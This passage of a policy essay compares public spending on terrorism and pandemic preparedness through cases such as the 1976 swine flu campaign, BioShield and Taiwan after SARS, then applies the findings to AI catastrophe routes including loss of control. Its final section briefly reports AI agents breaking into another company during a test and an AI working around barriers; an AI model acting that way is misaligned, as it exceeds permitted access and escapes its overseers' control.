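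The model fits airports well. In 2010 the Department of Homeland Security began installing full-body scanners, which would cost $1.2 billion a year. The Government Accountability Office had called a cost-benefit analysis important, but Mueller and Stewart found no sign that the department had done one. Airport screening for COVID-19 was similar. Between January and September 2020, American officials screened about 766,000 arriving air travellers, mostly by taking temperatures and asking about symptoms, and found nine infections.

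The model fits the budget as a whole less well. Spending on domestic intelligence, which voters can't see, also rose after 2001, and the wars cost more than any domestic measure. The model is mainly about how governments divide counterterrorism money, so it explains why they buy too many scanners better than why the total is so large. It also suggests a reason they neglect pandemics, since much of the work that prevents outbreaks, such as laboratory testing and contact tracing, is as invisible to voters as the work of informers.

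### Why voters might punish prevention

*Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) offers an explanation for why governments underprepare. In its model, prevention costs money now and brings benefits later, and voters don't know politicians' motives. The voters are fully rational and certain that their leaders spend too little on prevention, yet they re-elect those leaders at very high rates and would vote out anyone who spent more.

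A simplified example shows how that can happen. Suppose a mayor can build a flood wall that costs each voter $100. One time in five, the wall will save each voter $300. Otherwise it will save nothing. The mayor knows which it is, but voters will find out only long after the next election. Four mayors in five are honest and build only useful walls, while the fifth has friends in the construction business and would build any wall.

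If mayors did as they liked, 16 percent of them would be honest and build a useful wall, and 20 percent would be crooked and build whatever they could. A mayor who builds would therefore have a 56 percent chance of being crooked. A new candidate has only a 20 percent chance, so voters should replace any mayor who builds a wall.

Mayors can work this out too. If they value the job enough, honest mayors stop building useful walls and crooked mayors stop building useless ones. Since all mayors now behave alike, voters have no reason to replace them, and almost all win re-election. The town would be better off tolerating some corruption, because if voters let mayors build, the useful walls would outweigh the useless ones by an average of $24 per voter. But voters can't credibly promise to do so, because once a wall goes up, it makes sense for them to replace the mayor.

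Voters could have the same suspicion about vaccine factories, because the government pays a company now for a benefit that may come in thirty years. But they should be even more suspicious of security contracts, where secrecy makes waste harder to find. The model can explain the difference in spending only if voters trust politicians' motives more on terrorism than on health, and it gives no reason why they should.

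### Swine flu, 1976

The 1976 vaccination campaign gave American health officials a reason to fear blame for doing too much. Early that year, an influenza virus that seemed related to the 1918 strain spread among soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one of them. David Sencer, the director of the CDC, recommended vaccinating the whole country before the next winter. In March, President Gerald Ford announced the programme alongside Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, who had developed the two polio vaccines, and Congress provided $135 million. When insurers refused to cover the vaccine makers, Congress made the government liable for any injuries.

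Vaccination began in October, and more than 40 million Americans got the vaccine within ten weeks. The virus never spread beyond the base. Doctors began to report cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that usually passes but can kill, and later studies found about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated. The government stopped the programme in December. In February 1977 the new Carter administration dismissed Sencer.

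His decision was more defensible than the outcome makes it look. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the episode for the government, reported that experts had privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2 and 20 percent. The 1957 influenza pandemic killed roughly 100,000 Americans, so a 2 percent chance of another like it means 2,000 expected deaths. About 30 vaccinated people with Guillain-Barré syndrome died. Even at 2 percent, vaccinating everybody would have saved more lives than that on average, if the vaccine prevented more than a small fraction of pandemic deaths. Officials did have a cheaper option, which Sabin came to favour. They could have made and stored the vaccine, then waited to see whether the virus spread, at the risk of starting too late.

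France had a similar experience in 2009. The health minister, Roselyne Bachelot, ordered 94 million doses of vaccine against a new influenza that turned out to be mild. Only about 6 million people took it, and her opponents accused her of squandering public money. By early 2020 the French state's stock of surgical masks had shrunk from about a billion to 117 million. The ridicule of Bachelot can't be the whole reason for that decline, because cost-cutting and bureaucratic changes also contributed.

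By contrast, George Tenet, who directed the CIA when it missed the September 2001 plot, kept his job for almost three more years. Two cases prove little, but they suggest that public health officials can be blamed more for overreacting than security officials are for missing an attack.

### Agencies, contractors and health departments

Once a government has set up a large agency, the people who work for it and sell to it have a reason to defend its budget. The Department of Homeland Security's suppliers often hire its former officials. After the failed underwear bombing of December 2009, the former homeland security secretary Michael Chertoff argued publicly for full-body scanners. His consulting firm had a client that made them, though he may well have believed in the scanners anyway. In the Patriot Act of 2001, Congress also guaranteed every state a minimum share of the main security grants,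 so for several years Wyoming received several times as much per resident as New York.

An agency with a secure budget has little reason to ask whether it needs the money. The Government Accountability Office asked the Department of Homeland Security to compare the costs and benefits of scanning every shipping container bound for the United States. The department agreed that a study would be useful but said it would put "significant burdens on agency resources". Mueller and Stewart thought a few analysts could have done the work within a year. They also quote Benjamin Friedman, a security analyst unrelated to the survey discussed earlier, who says experts at think tanks find it easier to write about how to control a danger than about how large it is. He adds that few of them publish work that hurts the organisations that pay them.

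Public health has weaker defenders. Its money goes to state agencies and nearly 3,000 local health departments, many of them tiny, which compete with schools and roads for county funds. The people it protects rarely know they were protected, since nobody can identify who would otherwise have caught a disease. Drug companies and hospitals lobby heavily, but earn most of their money from treating ordinary illness.

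Preparedness has done better where a supplier lobbies for it. The New York Times reported in 2021 that for most of the previous decade the Strategic National Stockpile had spent nearly half of its annual budget on anthrax vaccines from Emergent BioSolutions. Meanwhile, it had not replaced most of the respirator masks it handed out during the 2009 influenza pandemic. Lobbying isn't the only possible reason, because anthrax is a potential weapon and officials may have cared more about an attack than about an epidemic.

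Organised interests do more to explain why spending continues than why it starts. The Department of Homeland Security didn't exist in 2001, so it can't have lobbied for its own creation, but its presence can help explain why security spending held up afterwards and preparedness grants did not.

### Who pays to watch for outbreaks

Much counterterrorism protects the country that pays for it. A guard at an American airport protects people in America and may push attackers towards other countries. Each government therefore has a reason to spend more than it would if they all decided together, because some of its spending moves the danger to its neighbours. Intelligence can protect other countries too, because an agency that uncovers a plot can warn its allies.

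Disease surveillance helps every country, so each has a reason to leave it to the others. Suppose a network of laboratories would cost a poor country $10 million a year and reduce the world's expected losses from pandemics by $200 million, including $5 million of the country's own losses. The world would gain twenty times what the network costs, but the country would lose money by building it. Surveillance also depends heavily on the country that does it worst. If nine countries can detect a new virus within a week and a tenth takes two months, an outbreak that starts in the tenth may reach the other nine before anyone recognises it.

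Countries can also suffer for detecting an outbreak. In November 2021 scientists in South Africa reported a new variant of the coronavirus, later named Omicron. Within days Britain, the United States and the European Union had restricted travel from southern Africa. A government that expects this treatment has a reason to look less hard for outbreaks or to delay reporting them.

Rich countries could solve part of the problem by paying for preparedness in poorer ones, but they have paid little. Think Global Health's *Funding Pandemic Preparedness* puts aid for pandemic preparedness at $374 million in 2019, less than 1 percent of all health aid. This aid had risen after the 2009 influenza pandemic and again during the Ebola epidemic of 2014 and 2015. Another $5.2 billion went to strengthening health systems, some of which would also help in a pandemic.

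The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank has hosted since 2022, was meant to make preparedness funding steadier. It awarded $885 million in its first two rounds of grants and in emergency grants against mpox. The WHO and the World Bank estimated in 2022 that preparedness needed an extra $10.5 billion a year in international finance, so the awards would cover about one month of that gap. In 2024 the Biden administration pledged up to $667 million on the condition that other donors gave twice as much. This kind of condition is a standard remedy for free-riding, because a donor who gives less also reduces the American contribution.

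The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025 by 124 votes to none with 11 abstentions, is meant to give poor countries a reason to monitor for disease outbreaks. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would set aside 20 percent of their pandemic vaccines, drugs and tests for the WHO, donating at least half of that. Governments agreed to this exchange in principle but left the details, which would require them to give something up, to an annex that the assembly aimed to finish by May 2026. Countries can't sign until the assembly has adopted the annex, and the agreement takes effect only after 60 of them have ratified it.

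The United States took no part in the final negotiations. President Trump ordered its withdrawal from the WHO on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect in January 2026. In the order, he complained that the United States paid far more than China, which has a much larger population. The United States had been the largest donor, giving about $1.28 billion over 2022 and 2023. The WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth.

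Free-riding doesn't fully explain the withdrawal. The American contribution was about $640 million a year, a little over 1 percent of the country's expected annual loss from pandemic influenza on Fan and colleagues' figures. If the WHO reduced that loss by even 2 percent, the United States would gain by staying, whatever China paid. Trump also blamed the WHO for mishandling COVID-19, and an administration that thought the organisation useless would see no benefit in staying. The administration has since looked for benefits it doesn't have to share by signing health agreements with individual African governments, beginning with Kenya in December 2025.

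### Leaders who did not overreact

Mueller and Stewart think that officials exaggerate the political danger of restraint after an attack. After a suicide bomber killed 241 American servicemen in Lebanon in 1983, President Reagan made some speeches, later withdrew the troops and easily won re-election in 1984. After a bomb destroyed an airliner over Lockerbie in 1988, killing 187 Americans, the government relied mainly on patient police work. President Clinton withdrew from Somalia after American deaths there in 1993 and did little in response to the bombings of an American barracks in Saudi Arabia in 1996 and the USS Cole in 2000. Mueller and Stewart find no sign that voters punished him. India did not retaliate against Pakistan for the 2008 Mumbai attacks. In 2009 an army psychiatrist killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas, and a year later Americans had largely forgotten it.

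Some of these examples are weaker than they look. Reagan invaded Grenada two days after the bombing in Lebanon, which drew public attention away from the attack, although his officials had begun planning the invasion earlier. The Lockerbie bomb exploded after the 1988 election. Most of the other American victims were soldiers abroad. Mueller and Stewart also cite Spain, which responded to the 2004 Madrid train bombings with police work. But the government in office at the time of the attack lost an election three days later. Many voters were angry that it had blamed Basque separatists for a jihadist bombing, so the defeat may have had little to do with its failure to prevent the attack.

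President Bush's experience after September 2001 supports Mueller and Stewart more strongly than most of their own examples. He had been in office for eight months when the worst terrorist attack in history happened, and his approval rating initially rose to about 90 percent. This is evidence that a leader can survive failing to prevent an attack, but because he responded with great force, it doesn't show whether a leader can survive responding with restraint.

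However, officials act on the blame they expect, and they may expect too much. A minister who wrongly believes that voters will punish restraint has the same reason to overspend as one who is right. In that case, the incentive explanation depends partly on officials misjudging voters.

None of Mueller and Stewart's examples covers the situation Fallows was also writing about, in which a politician cuts security spending and an attack follows. The leaders they describe reacted mildly to an attack but had made no such cut. Britain came close to Fallows's situation in 2017. Theresa May had been home secretary while the police lost almost 20,000 officers, and attacks in Manchester and at London Bridge killed 30 people during the election campaign she called as prime minister. Her opponents blamed the police cuts, even though her government had increased the counterterrorism budget. Her party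 lost its majority, and the attacks were only one of several reasons.

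## Cases that separate the explanations

Fear, moral judgement and political incentives could each explain why states overspend on terrorism and underprepare for pandemics. A terrorist attack has a culprit, frightening pictures and officials to blame, while a pandemic that hasn't started has none of these. To tell the explanations apart, we need cases that have some of these features but not others.

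If fear drives spending, governments should spend as much after a frightening outbreak as after a frightening attack, and little on an enemy who hasn't struck recently. Budgets should also shrink as memories fade. If voters' sense that deliberate harm is wrong drives spending, governments should consistently spend more against a deliberate epidemic than against an equally deadly natural one, whether or not either has been in the news. If officials mainly protect their careers, spending should depend on what they expect voters to blame them for, and high spending should last only where the initial money creates an agency, law or industry that sustains it.

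### Anthrax and influenza

In September and October 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to several news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Until then the federal government had spent less than $1 billion a year on protecting civilians from biological weapons. *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* (Sell and Watson, 2013) counted $24.4 billion in federal biodefense funding over fiscal 2001 to 2005 and at least $5.4 billion every year from then until 2013.

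Some of this went to Project BioShield, which President Bush proposed in January 2003. Drug companies had little reason to develop a new anthrax vaccine, since hardly anybody would buy one in a normal year, so the government promised to buy it. Congress set aside $5.6 billion and released it in instalments in 2004, 2005 and 2009, so companies could see years ahead that the money was available. While Congress was working on the scheme, SARS, a new coronavirus, killed nearly 800 people worldwide. According to *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID‐19*, the money still went only to dangers that the Department of Homeland Security considered terrorist threats, such as smallpox, anthrax, botulinum toxin and nuclear radiation.

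BioShield's first big contract, $877 million for an anthrax vaccine, collapsed in 2006 after the manufacturer missed a deadline. Later purchases went better. *The pharmaceuticalisation of security* reports contracts worth more than $2 billion and 11 new products in the national stockpile, though it adds that people still debate how well the programme has worked.

In November 2005, Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for an influenza pandemic. The H5N1 strain of avian influenza had by then killed about 60 people, all in Asia. It rarely spread from person to person, but it killed about 60 percent of the people known to have caught it. Within eight months Congress provided about $6.1 billion, slightly more than BioShield's ten-year fund. State health departments eventually received $550 million for pandemic planning, according to *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*.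 So Congress was willing to spend heavily against a natural disease that had not yet killed an American. Fear of blame probably helped, because Hurricane Katrina had flooded New Orleans two months before the request and Bush's government had looked badly unprepared.

BioShield's funding outlasted that of the influenza plan, which Congress had paid for with one-off emergency funds. HHS's *Public Health and Social Services Emergency Fund (PHSSEF)* records only $72 million for pandemic influenza in the department's emergency fund in each of 2015 and 2016, although the CDC did some influenza work under its own budget. In those years BioShield, whose reserve had run out, received $255 million and then $510 million in ordinary yearly funding. The gap later narrowed. The administration's request for 2019 kept BioShield at $510 million, while ASPR put influenza and other emerging diseases at $245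 million.

The Johns Hopkins tallies, which cover the whole government, show how much presidents requested in each category, in billions of dollars:

| Category | Fiscal 2015 | Fiscal 2017 | Fiscal 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity (attacks and laboratory accidents) | 1.5 | 1.64 | 1.53 |
| Pandemic influenza and emerging diseases | 0.95 | 1.33 | 1.39 |
| Radiological and nuclear security | 2.0 | 2.45 | 2.48 |
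| Chemical security | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| General preparedness for many hazards | 7.7 | 7.10 | 6.67 |
| Total | 12.5 | 12.95 | 12.45 |

The 2015 budget request had $1.58 for biosecurity for every dollar against natural outbreaks, and the 2018 request had $1.10. The 2018 figures come from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *President's proposed FY2018 budget includes largest cut to health security programs* (2017). That request would have cut health security as a whole by 9 percent and biosecurity by 6 percent, but increased funding for influenza and emerging diseases by 3 percent. The 2019 request again proposed cutting biosecurity and raising influenza funding.

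Disease therefore seems to attract somewhat more money when an enemy could cause it, but the difference is far smaller than the five-to-one gap between homeland security and health security. The comparison can't settle how large the difference is, because more than half the money is for general preparedness, which helps against both natural and deliberate epidemics, and because equal spending may already favour the deliberate kind. The expected toll of a pandemic like COVID-19 is about 10,000 American deaths a year, while biological attacks have killed five Americans this century. Someone who expects a terrorist to release a contagious engineered virus would reply that five deaths are a poor guide to the danger, and no record is long enough to refute that.

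Nobody in government chose this split either. Watson and Watson point out that neither the White House budget office nor Congress officially tracks health security as a whole, so the totals are the sum of many separate decisions. One group of agencies does plan the budget for drugs, vaccines and stockpiles together, and influenza gets the most money in it. ASPR put spending for 2017 to 2021 at $4.3 billion for pandemic influenza, $2.0 billion for anthrax and $1.2 billion for smallpox, with estimates for the last two years. Although smallpox gets less than influenza, $1.2 billion is a lot for a disease that vaccination eradicated from nature in the 1970s, and the only plausible reason to spend it is that someone might bring smallpox back.

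The anthrax money also paid for much of the country's preparedness against natural disease. Of the $78.8 billion that Sell and Watson counted from 2001 to 2014, including the 2014 request, $64.9 billion went to programmes that also served other purposes, such as infectious disease research and grants to help hospitals cope with a surge of patients. *Giants on Clay Feet* reports that $1.1 billion of the January 2002 bioterrorism bill was for preparedness, including disease surveillance and extra hospital capacity. Without an attacker, public health departments would probably have had smaller budgets to begin with.

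The anthrax letters help to separate intent from attributability, because for years nobody knew who had sent them. When Congress created BioShield in 2004, it needed to know only that the attack was deliberate. In 2008 the FBI named Bruce Ivins, an army scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines and had just killed himself. A panel of the National Academies later judged that the scientific evidence alone could not prove his guilt. If the FBI was right, the response to the letters also carried a risk, since it gave many more scientists access to the kind of material that Ivins used.

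But the first anthrax letters were posted a week after the September 11 attacks. BioShield may have been a response more to the attacks than to the letters, and budget data cannot separate the two effects.

### Terrorism before September 2001

Al-Qaeda was already an enemy of the United States in the late 1990s. Osama bin Laden publicly declared war on the country in 1996. In 1998 al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa, killing 224 people, 12 of them Americans. In 2000 it killed 17 sailors on the USS Cole.

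Officials who followed al-Qaeda were alarmed. In December 1998 George Tenet, the director of the CIA, wrote in a memo to his deputies that the country was at war with al-Qaeda and that he wanted no resources spared. The 9/11 Commission found that the memo had little effect. The FBI's counterterrorism budget had tripled in the mid-1990s, after bombings in New York and Oklahoma City, but it hardly changed between 1998 and 2001. In 2000 the bureau still had twice as many agents working on drugs as on terrorism. On 10 September 2001 the attorney general, John Ashcroft, rejected the FBI's appeal for more counterterrorism money.

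One proposal shows how much difference the September 11 attacks made. Early in 2001 a commission led by two former senators, Gary Hart and Warren Rudman, warned of a large attack on American soil. It recommended a new homeland security agency that would include the Coast Guard, the Customs Service and the Border Patrol. In March a congressman introduced a bill to create the agency, but it did not pass. In November 2002, after the attacks, Congress created a much larger department on the same lines, although the enemy and his intentions had not changed.

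Polls measure salience independently of budgets. When Gallup asked Americans to name the country's most important problem, fewer than 1 percent said terrorism before the September 11 attacks, and about 46 percent did in October 2001. Total counterterrorism spending grew from $16 billion in 2001 to $260 billion in 2008, by the Stimson group's count. Both changes support the view that fear increases spending.

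The attacks were new information as well as a shock, because few officials had believed that al-Qaeda could kill thousands of people in one morning. Even a government that calculated expected losses perfectly would have raised its estimate of the risk, and its budget, in September 2001. But it would not have raised them sixteenfold if the break-even calculations are anywhere near right.

The government was already funding counterterrorism before the September 11 attacks. It spent $16 billion in 2001, when almost nobody outside the security agencies was worried about terrorism. Even before adjusting for inflation, that is more than the $13.6 billion it requested in fiscal 2019 for all health security, which includes natural epidemics, nerve gas, nuclear accidents and general preparedness. The moral explanation can account for this difference, while fear can't. But another possible explanation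 is that the FBI, the CIA and the Pentagon had been fighting enemies for decades and could take on another.

### Taiwan after SARS and South Korea after MERS

SARS reached Taiwan in 2003. In April the authorities sealed a hospital in Taipei with about a thousand patients, visitors and staff inside, and in May the health minister resigned. The government then set up a national command centre for epidemics, strengthened its law on infectious diseases and began stockpiling masks.

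On 31 December 2019, when reports emerged of an unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, Taiwanese officials began boarding flights from the city to check passengers. The command centre took charge on 20 January. Within about a week the government had banned mask exports and linked travel records to health insurance records, so that doctors could see where their patients had been. Seven people in Taiwan died of COVID-19 in 2020.

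In May 2015 a traveller brought MERS, another coronavirus, home to South Korea, where it spread through hospitals that the government at first refused to name. It killed 38 people. The president's approval rating fell and the health minister lost his job. The national assembly gave investigators wider powers to trace patients through phone and bank card records, and a new procedure let regulators approve diagnostic tests quickly in an emergency. In late January 2020, with four known cases in the country, health officials asked companies to develop a test for the new virus, and they approved the first one about a week later. About 900 South Koreans died of COVID-19 that year.

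In 2020 COVID-19 killed about 0.3 people per million in Taiwan and 18 per million in South Korea, compared with more than 1,000 per million in the United States. Preparation can't explain the whole difference, because Japan lost about 28 people per million and New Zealand about 5, and neither had suffered a SARS or MERS epidemic. Taiwan was also slow to vaccinate old people, and by the end of 2022 about 15,000 people there had died, although that was still a far lower rate than in the United States.

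Canada better tests whether a vivid epidemic is enough to keep a government prepared, because SARS killed 44 people there, mostly in and around Toronto. Canada founded a national public health agency in 2004, and Ontario bought about 55 million masks. By 2017 most of Ontario's stockpile had expired. COVID-19 killed about 400 people per million in Canada in 2020. So a vivid epidemic led three governments to prepare, but one of them let much of the preparation lapse.

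Taiwan may have avoided doing the same over those 17 years because it had an adversary, though not one that spread diseases. Beijing claims the island and keeps it out of the World Health Organization. Taiwanese officials remembered that China had concealed SARS for months in 2003, and they assumed that Beijing would not tell them the truth and that the WHO would not help much. South Korea, which is still formally at war with the North, also has a population used to civil defence drills and a state with strong emergency powers. So neither country is a pure case of salience without an enemy.

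The memory of SARS may even have been harmful where the disease had done little damage. Ashley Fox, who studies the politics of health policy, suggested early in the COVID-19 pandemic that policymakers were falsely reassured by comparing the new virus with SARS and MERS, which other countries had contained. In her account, they overlooked how much work the containment had taken. The effect of the availability heuristic depends on what people remember. People in Taiwan remembered a sealed hospital, but Americans remembered a scare that came to nothing, as they had after the swine flu campaign of 1976.

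Taiwan and South Korea achieved this by changing laws, training people and deciding in advance who would be in charge, rather than through large permanent budgets. Measuring preparedness only by spending would miss most of what worked.

### The American pandemic plan of 2021

COVID-19 was about as salient as September 11. In April 2020, about 45 percent of Americans told Gallup that it was the country's most important problem. In September 2021, with the death toll above 600,000, the White House published a plan to spend $65.3 billion over seven to ten years preparing for the next pandemic. The plan included $24.2 billion for vaccines and aimed to have one ready for testing, and if possible approved, within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Eric Lander, the president's science adviser, compared it to the Apollo programme. It would have cost $6.5 billion to $9.3 billion a year, about a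 tenth of what Mueller and Stewart say the United States had added each year to fight terrorism at home.

Congress never funded the plan as a whole. In November 2021 the House of Representatives passed a spending bill with about $10 billion for public health and pandemic preparedness, but the bill died in the Senate. ASPR said President Biden's 2023 budget included $40 billion over five years for its own pandemic work. His 2024 budget cut the request to $20 billion over five years for four health agencies, including about $6.1 billion for the CDC. HHS's *Public Health and Social Services Emergency Fund* presents this as money for the priorities of the 2021 plan and a later biodefence strategy. Congress provided neither the $40 billion nor the $20 billion.

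Congress did pass a law in December 2022 that created a White House office for pandemic preparedness, but the second Trump administration has left the office almost empty. According to the Congressional Research Service, the CDC's core funding stayed between about $6.5 billion and $8 billion from 2011 to 2021, rose in 2022 and 2023, and has been roughly flat since, at $9.2 billion in 2026. Prices rose by about a fifth between 2021 and 2026, so even after the worst pandemic in a century, the CDC probably has no more purchasing power than it had at the top of the earlier range. Funding for the national stockpile increased more, to $1 billion in 2026, compared with the $575 million that the first Trump administration requested for 2019.

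Before the pandemic, U.S. spending to help other countries detect and control outbreaks had followed the same course. Michaud, Moss and Kates, in *The U.S. Government and Global Health Security*, put it at $390 million in 2006 and $402 million in 2017, with spikes for Ebola and Zika in between. After inflation, it fell by about 15 percent over that period.

COVID-19 drew so much attention without a lasting increase in preparedness spending that it counts against the fear explanation. Defenders of that explanation could reply that the disease caused too little dread. Fox argued that COVID-19 was less frightening than Ebola because it killed through familiar complications such as pneumonia, and mainly killed older people. She thought the panic would have been much greater if it had killed children at the same rate. That may be right, but the country was still frightened enough to close its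 schools.

A political explanation fits better. COVID-19 became a partisan issue within months, whereas the parties had agreed about who attacked the country in 2001. Many voters blamed officials for lockdowns and vaccine mandates, so a politician who supported preparedness risked blame for overreacting. In August 2025 the health department cancelled 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million, although the technology had produced the COVID-19 vaccines most widely used in the United States.

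Other governments had the same memory and did somewhat more. In 2022 Germany signed contracts worth up to €2.9 billion to keep manufacturers ready until 2029 to make about 80 million vaccine doses a year. This is close to what Glennerster and colleagues recommend. Britain put more than £200 million into a vaccine manufacturing centre near Oxford, then sold it in 2022 to an American company, Catalent, which soon stopped work on the building. At the end of that year Britain agreed a ten-year partnership with the vaccine maker Moderna, which has since opened a factory nearby. Salience did produce lasting investment in some places, so American politics must explain part of the American failure.

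### Allies with the same enemy

Mueller and Stewart found that Britain, Canada and Australia spend proportionately less than half as much on homeland security as the United States does, although al-Qaeda and Islamic State have attacked or threatened them too. Britain's counterterrorism budget of a little over £2 billion was about 0.1 percent of its national income in 2017. American homeland security spending was nearly 0.4 percent of national income, although that total includes some border and infrastructure protection that Britain counts elsewhere.

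If having an enemy determined the budget, these figures would be closer together. All four countries did expand their counterterrorism efforts. Britain's spending on counterterrorism, intelligence and resilience rose from about £1 billion a year in 2001 to £2.5 billion in 2007, two years after the London bombings. Australia's domestic security service roughly tripled its staff in the decade after 2001, during which a bomb in Bali killed 88 Australians.

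The size of the attack explains some of the difference, since nothing in Britain or Australia came close to September 11. But Canada had already lost as large a share of its population in one attack as the United States lost in 2001. In June 1985 a bomb that Sikh extremists had put on a flight from Canada destroyed an Air India airliner off the coast of Ireland. It killed 329 people, about 270 of them Canadians, or about 10 per million Canadians.

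Canada did not create anything like the Department of Homeland Security after the 1985 Air India bombing. Most of the victims were of Indian descent, and the Canadian prime minister telephoned his Indian counterpart to offer condolences, as if the loss were India's. A public inquiry in 2010 criticised the government's failures before and after the bombing and found that Canadians had been slow to see it as a Canadian tragedy. The case had intent, dread and a high death toll, but the public did not feel that the attack had been on them. That feeling affects salience as well as moral outrage.

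Part of the gap may reflect the greater threat to the United States and the intelligence it shares with its allies, but federal grants also gave every state a stake in the budget. American voters don't seem to insist on every measure. Mueller and Stewart, cited by the economics blog Conversable Economist, note that the government has let short scissors and small knives back onto planes, dropped the colour-coded alerts and let many passengers keep their shoes on, without much protest.

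### The cases side by side

The table adds one case not yet discussed. In 1995 the religious sect Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve gas, on the Tokyo underground, killing 13 people at the time and injuring thousands. The table's judgements about dread and salience are rough.

| Case | Human adversary | Author known | Dread | Salience | Lasting result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air India bombing, Canada, 1985 | Yes | Suspected early | High | Low | Little |
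| Tokyo gas attack, Japan, 1995 | Yes | Yes | High | High | Modest |
| Al-Qaeda before September 2001, United States | Yes | Yes | High | Low | Steady, moderate budget |
| September 11 attacks, United States | Yes | Yes | High | Very high | Very large budget and a new department |
| Anthrax letters, United States, 2001 | Yes | Not for seven years | High | High | Large budget |
| London bombings, Britain, 2005 | Yes | Yes | High | High | Larger budget, well below the American share |
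| SARS, Taiwan, 2003 | No | – | High | High | Command centre and stockpile that worked in 2020 |
| SARS, Canada, 2003 | No | – | High | High | New agency, lapsed stockpile |
| Avian influenza, United States, 2005 | No | – | High | High | $6.1 billion at once, little later |
| MERS, South Korea, 2015 | No | – | High | High | New powers and rapid testing, used in 2020 |
| COVID-19, United States, from 2020 | No | – | Mixed | Very high | Little beyond the emergency |

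No single feature seems enough to produce heavy, lasting spending. Threats that had an adversary but little public attention drew moderate sums before 2001 and little in Canada. Public attention brought in money quickly even when there was no adversary, but whether anything lasted depended on what governments did while that attention was high. Taiwan and South Korea wrote preparedness into laws and routines after ministers had lost their jobs, while the American influenza plan remained a one-off payment.

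The largest lasting budgets all followed a salient attack by an enemy, but Japan shows that such an attack isn't always enough. After the Tokyo attack, police arrested Aum's leaders within months, and the threat largely went away. American mass shootings haven't led to heavy spending either. Such spending seems to require an enemy who people expect will come back and who belongs to the other side, and a lone gunman at home usually meets neither condition. The United States also responded to the Tokyo attack, with a 1996 law to train emergency crews in American cities for chemical and biological attacks.

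The anthrax letters suggest that knowing who the attacker is matters little once people are sure there is one. Dread is high in nearly every row of the table, so these cases can't show what happens without it.

These conclusions rest on very few independent events. The American rows for 2001 describe a single autumn, and much of Britain's spending was a response to the same attacks. Taiwan and South Korea are small, rich and within reach of a hostile neighbour, and they differ from the United States in health insurance, trust in officials and how much access the state has to private records. There is also a risk of calling an event salient because a government reacted to it. Gallup's figures avoid this problem for September 11 and COVID-19, but no comparable figures cover the other rows, so the comparison of those two events is the firmest in the table. Nearly equal shares of Americans called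 each one the country's biggest problem, but COVID-19 left a smaller mark on the budget despite killing hundreds of times as many people.

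## Which of these features AI catastrophe has

The largest lasting budgets in these cases followed an attack that everybody had seen, by an enemy people expected to return. AI catastrophe may not take that form, because it could happen in at least three ways. A hostile group could use AI to make a weapon. Rival states could fight a war that AI systems start or make much worse. Or people could lose control of an AI system that then does enormous damage. Whether AI catastrophe is more like terrorism or a pandemic depends on which of these we have in mind.

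### Three routes

In 1993 Aum Shinrikyo, the sect that attacked the Tokyo underground two years later, sprayed anthrax from the roof of its Tokyo building. Nobody died, partly because the sect had grown a harmless strain used in vaccines. People who worry about misuse fear that an AI system could give such a group the expert help it lacked. The result would be a terrorist attack with a far higher death toll, so it would involve a human adversary and cause plenty of dread. Biological terrorism ranked ninth out of 100 for worry in Friedman's survey. Finding the attackers could take time, as it did after the anthrax letters, though the company that made the AI model would probably be easier to identify. Officials could expect to be blamed, as the FBI and the CIA were after September 2001. Nobody has yet killed large numbers of people with AI's help, so people picture older attacks.

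War with a rival state also has a human adversary, and Friedman's respondents ranked nuclear war seventh among the threats they worried about. Attribution is easy for a missile, hard for a cyberattack, and hardest if neither side meant to start a war. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system wrongly reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. An AI system that responded faster than an officer could think would remove that check. Leaders also fear blame for falling behind a rival, which gives them a reason to build more AI. The threat is fairly salient. According to Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025), nearly nine in ten American adults thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years.

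Loss of control should score high on both dimensions that Slovic and colleagues found, because it is uncontrollable and catastrophic, and also new and poorly understood. People could usually trace the harm to the company that built the system. Officials have had less to fear, because voters don't agree on who should prevent loss of control. The examples that come to mind are mostly films, plus a few small incidents, such as when OpenAI's agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, during a test in July 2026.

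The table compares the three routes with the two older threats. The entries are rough judgements.

| Threat | Human adversary | Dread | Attributability | Blame on officials | Salience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | Yes | High | High | High | High |
| Natural pandemic | No | High | Low | Mixed, including for overreacting | High during an outbreak, low afterwards |
| AI misuse by a hostile group | Yes | High | Medium for the attacker, higher for the AI company | High | Medium, from older attacks |
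| AI conflict with a rival state | Yes | High | High for open attack, low for cyberattack or accidental war | High, partly for falling behind | Medium |
| Loss of control over AI | Disputed | High in theory, mixed in surveys | High, to a company | Low so far | Low to medium |

If the earlier cases are any guide, governments are likely to fund defenses against AI misuse readily, through agencies that already fight terrorism. Fear of a rival state is likely to attract even more money, though much of it would pay for more capable AI. Preventing loss of control would be the hardest to fund between incidents, as pandemic preparedness is.

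### An enemy or a faulty product

An AI system that looks for a way around a barrier adapts more like the underwear bomber than like influenza. Whether it intends harm is debatable, but budgets depend on whether officials and voters treat it as an enemy.

Two computer failures show how much it can matter whether harm is deliberate. In May 2017 the WannaCry malware locked more than 200,000 computers around the world and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea, and in 2018 the United States charged a North Korean programmer. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers, grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. An executive apologised to Congress, and an airline sued. The accident hit far more machines, but governments treated it as a company's mistake.

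Friedman's respondents made a similar distinction, ranking nuclear war 21st for spending and nuclear meltdowns 49th, though they put both in the top ten for government responsibility. So a loss of control over AI that looked like a meltdown would probably attract less money than one that looked like an attack.

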